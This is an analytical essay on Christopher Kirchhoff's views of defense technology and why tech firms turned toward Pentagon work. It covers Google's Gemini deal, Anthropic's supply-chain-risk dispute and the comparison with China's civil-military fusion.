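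At the end of the Goldsmith interview, Kirchhoff said war was something to "avoid at all costs" and hoped that the United States would adopt technology fast enough to create "overwhelming superiority" and deter it. This is a moral argument, since an engineer who helps to prevent a war may save far more lives than one who stays out of military work. But wanting the United States to be far ahead fits poorly with what he told Cowen, which was that he wanted parity because it is stabilizing. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that American margins would always be thin, because most of the technology is for sale around the world. Perhaps he regards parity as the minimum and superiority as the hope, but a rival that sees the United States trying to get far ahead has good reason to race.

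Deterrence is hard to test, because when it works, nothing happens. It also concerns only what other countries do. Many of the objectors worried about what their own government would do with the technology, and superiority over rivals does nothing to restrain that government.

### What he grants

While he worked at the Pentagon, Kirchhoff gave part of his salary to Human Rights Watch through the government's charity drive, which he called "wonderfully subversive for a Pentagon employee". He valued the group's research in conflict zones and thought every national security official should read it. The donations therefore don't mean he agreed with its campaign against autonomous weapons.

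He also told ChinaTalk that the emails he received before American drone strikes were among the "things you can't unsee", and that they weighed on him when he left DIU. He clearly isn't indifferent to the killing, but he had chosen a career in national security and knew what he was part of, while the people labeling Maven's images did not.

Kirchhoff made his most important concession on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, when the host, James Lindsay, asked whether the military might end up with a way of fighting that it could not control very well. Kirchhoff said it was "very much an open question" whether the military could harness the new systems safely. He explained that people have to plan in advance how an autonomous system will behave when an enemy has cut communications. He also warned that it is "sometimes too easy to accidentally start a war", citing the Gulf of Tonkin, where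 a mistaken report of an attack on American ships in 1964 helped draw the United States into the Vietnam War.

The academics had feared something similar, that commanders would remove the human because they had come to trust the software. In Kirchhoff's example, the enemy jams the link, and a weapon that has to wait for a person's approval becomes useless. The pressure to remove the human may be harder to resist in this case, because it exists even if commanders don't trust the software. Kirchhoff concluded that the military would have to "be careful", but did not say what that would require or who could hold the Pentagon to it.

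## Why the technology industry turned toward defense work

By mid-2024, Kirchhoff believed that Silicon Valley had largely accepted working with the Pentagon. In the podcast by Goldsmith and colleagues, he said there was "a much greater willingness" to do so than when he and Shah took over DIU. He said faster contracts had won over investors, and wars in Europe and the Middle East had changed engineers' minds.

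### What had kept companies away

Snowden's 2013 disclosures did commercial as well as political damage. Kirchhoff told Goldsmith that the American government had tapped the connections between major internet companies to collect foreign intelligence. Customers abroad began to see those companies as extensions of American intelligence, and some lost business. When Carter flew to Silicon Valley to announce the new office, he was not welcome on Google's campus and had to give his speech at Stanford.

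Investors had a more practical complaint. Venture capital firms told start-ups they would withdraw support from any company that tried to sell to the government, and Kirchhoff thought this was fair. A contract under the standard federal rules took 18 to 24 months. Shah told the Council on Foreign Relations that a start-up has to prove its worth about every 18 months to raise more money, so it could fail while the Pentagon was still deciding. Even if it won a first contract, a competitor that knew the system better might take the larger production contract. The start-up would also need a second set of accounts for the Pentagon's auditors. The defense market was also much smaller, with a weapons budget that Kirchhoff put at $280 billion, against a consumer technology market of $25 trillion.

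Kirchhoff, unlike Shah, also counted engineers' aversion to military power as an obstacle.

### How Kirchhoff and Shah explain the change

Kirchhoff said the legal clause that Lauren Dailey found let DIU sign a contract in 10 to 14 days, while Shah said 60. They may have been timing different stages, but either figure is short enough for a start-up. Kirchhoff said the Pentagon had bought $70 billion of technology this way since 2016, mostly from firms that had never worked with it before. *Christopher Kirchhoff*, a later biography for The AI Conference, puts the total at $80 billion. He said these purchases had made venture funds willing to back start-ups that targeted the defense market from the beginning.

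He also admitted that the overwhelming share of the Pentagon's budget still went to traditional weapons programs. In one case he described, a willing company and a fast contract were not enough. DIU found a start-up, Capella Space, whose small radar satellites could watch North Korea's missiles through cloud and darkness. The Pentagon's leaders ordered $50 million for the deal, but the money never arrived. Kirchhoff said the main reason was a fear that Capella's success would weaken support in Congress for another contractor's spy satellites, which were years late and billions of dollars over budget.

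Kirchhoff also attributed the change to recent wars. He told Goldsmith that, with a land war on NATO's border and the Middle East in crisis, people could now see that the world was "more fragile than we thought". Engineers who had come to Silicon Valley to make the world better might therefore see defense work as a way to do it. Shah agreed that attitudes had "totally changed" after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

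This is a little odd coming from Shah, because if the problem was never philosophical, attitudes had less need to change. But a war also affects business, because governments spend more and investors can see which weapons sell. According to Fang, in *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, venture investment in American defense start-ups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to about $3 billion. This fits Kirchhoff's account of investors, but the period includes both DIU's new contracts and the invasion, so the growth doesn't show which mattered more.

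Others put more weight on money. Matthew Petti's October 2026 review in Reason of the journalist Sharon Weinberger's book *Valley of Death* quotes Clayton Williams, an investor whose drone companies had all been trying to make deliveries for Walmart five years earlier. Now they put the military first and get 90 percent of their revenue from it. The companies may have found a better customer without changing their view of the military.

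Kirchhoff also tends to describe the Pentagon as reforming itself and the companies as responding. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), technology firms and their investors lobbied to remake defense contracting. Both accounts can be true, since DIU had allies in the industry from the start, but some of the companies that Kirchhoff says the new rules attracted also helped write those rules.

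### Changed minds or lost leverage

Google's return to defense work is hard to explain by saying that war changed people's minds, because its executives already wanted that work in 2018 and the obstacle was their staff's opposition. Google could therefore have returned to the Pentagon even if no engineers had changed their minds, as long as they could no longer stop it.

The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* traces Google's return to defense work in stages. In December 2022 the company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". That reason is geopolitical, as Kirchhoff would expect, but also commercial. In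 December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform for all its personnel that runs on Gemini, Google's AI model.

In late April 2026, news reports said Google was agreeing to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". One clause in the contract says Gemini "should not be used for" spying on Americans en masse, or for autonomous weapons that people do not adequately supervise. Legal experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that if Gemini's built-in safeguards prevented a lawful use, Google would have to remove them.

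Close to 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. The number later grew to about 1,000, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously. Google went ahead anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful" and has since left over it. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had spoken out against mass surveillance, also left in the summer of 2026, but he has not publicly given the deal as his reason.

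Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that technology workers have less influence than they once did. She blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and said that companies want to move money into AI and think it may replace engineers. Staff had also never organized effectively, because the industry had usually treated them well. She added that after Maven, Google shut down its internal social network and many internal mailing lists. Word of Maven had first spread on a mailing list. The DeepMind researcher said that in 2026 some colleagues did not know there was a letter. A third of the early signatories asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

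These witnesses oppose the deal, so they would naturally think that their colleagues are afraid or uninformed, not that they disagree. Nearly 4,000 people signed in 2018, so a letter with 1,000 signatures could also mean that fewer engineers object. Google's policy is weak evidence either way, because it shows only what the executives who set it think they can do. A survey that asked technology workers the same questions before and after 2022 would be much better evidence, but neither Kirchhoff nor Shah cited one in these interviews. Both also spent their time with founders and investors who wanted the Pentagon's business.

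The employees' demands are better evidence of their attitudes toward military work than the number who signed. In 2018 they wanted Google out of "the business of war". In 2026 they asked it to refuse classified work, arguing that Google could not see how the military used Gemini there. About 800 Google employees had also signed a letter in February supporting Anthropic, which was already selling AI to the Pentagon. These requests suggest that employees had become somewhat more accepting of military work, as Kirchhoff claimed, although they may also have asked for less because they had less power.

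Giving in would also have cost Google far more than in 2018. Its share of Maven was worth $15 million, while the Pentagon's 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have handed the work to competitors. Protest still had some effect elsewhere. After OpenAI signed its deal, at least one senior employee resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

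Kirchhoff's explanation therefore fits start-ups and their investors better than it fits Google. Better contracts solved a real problem for investors. At Google, the wars may have softened some opposition, but management's stronger position is enough to explain why the company signed.

### A company that refused two uses

Anthropic had no objection to defense work as such. In July 2025 it won a $200 million Pentagon contract, and the government accepted its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. According to Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Pentagon changed its policy in January 2026, ordering that all its AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. By February it was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

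Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said its "strong preference" was to keep serving the Pentagon with these safeguards, and offered to help move the work to another supplier if the Pentagon wanted. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against foreign suppliers it considered security threats. He also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, points out that the laws Hegseth might have relied on do not allow a ban that broad.

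The Pentagon had a serious argument. Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, held that the government should have the final say on how it uses technology (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports his account of when defense leaders realized how much they depended on Anthropic and saw the risk of losing access. No armed force wants to discover during a war that a supplier objects to what it is doing. But as Rosen notes, the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by ending the contract and buying from someone else. Before the deadline, a senior defense official had told Axios that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price".

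In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

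In 2018, Google's staff and executives disagreed about whether the company should take part in a military project. Anthropic was already doing military work, and its employees supported Amodei. The company and the Pentagon disagreed about who sets the limits on that work. Kirchhoff's account of reluctant engineers who come to accept military work does not cover this kind of dispute. He had said that such work "can be done in ethical and moral ways", and Anthropic wanted its contract to include two ethical limits.

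### The comparison with China

Kirchhoff often contrasts the American approach with China's civil-military fusion, a policy of opening the country's technology industry to its armed forces. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that a Chinese start-up with a product useful to the military "might suddenly find" that it had an army officer on its board. On Conversations with Tyler, he said that President Xi Jinping had in effect directed every technology company to make its technology available to the military. He thought the United States led in generative AI because it had "a far freer market" and more freedom generally.

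Bilal (2025), in *Raj M. Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, Unit X*, finds this inconsistent. He says that Shah and Kirchhoff attack fusion as part of their criticism of authoritarian systems, then urge the United States to copy it on page 170. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, also says the boundary between civil and military technology is blurring.

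Bilal is right that the goals are similar, since both countries want their armed forces to adopt commercial technology quickly, but the methods differ. DIU invited companies to compete for contracts, and companies could ignore the invitation. Google left Maven in 2018 and suffered little beyond lost business and some distrust. Shah recalled that its withdrawal fed a belief in the Pentagon that "you can't trust these folks". Kirchhoff's contrast with China depends on companies being able to refuse as Google did, even when refusal is inconvenient.

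The Pentagon, like any customer, was also free to stop buying from Anthropic, but Hegseth threatened the company's business with others. Kirchhoff told ChinaTalk that the traditional defense industry is not a free market. A missile maker can hardly refuse the Pentagon's terms because it has few other customers, while an AI company can refuse because it earns most of its revenue elsewhere. A ban on dealing with military contractors puts pressure on that revenue. By Kirchhoff's own standard, this threat moves the United States some way toward the state direction he criticizes.

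It is still far from China's system. Anthropic could sue its own government, and it won one of its cases. In November 2026 it completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But according to Rosen, Chinese state-affiliated commentators took the dispute as confirmation that fusion gives China an advantage the United States lacks.

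Kirchhoff is not known to have said what he thinks of the dispute. In 2025 he joined Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models and builds AI systems for the Pentagon. In his statement on joining, he credited DIU with setting off a $230 billion defense technology sector and called Thunderforge, a military planning system Scale was developing, "the most important project in national security today". He now has a commercial interest in the Pentagon buying more AI, which he did not have in the same way when he gave his 2024 interviews.

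In his latest known interview, Axios' *Chris Kirchhoff* (December 2025), he wanted the Pentagon to spend more, and faster, on venture-backed companies. He did not "worry about the killer robots quite yet", because reliable AI systems are very difficult to build. He did not mention Google's dropped pledges. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public two months after the interview, so his 2024 praise of the freer American market shouldn't be read as support for either side.
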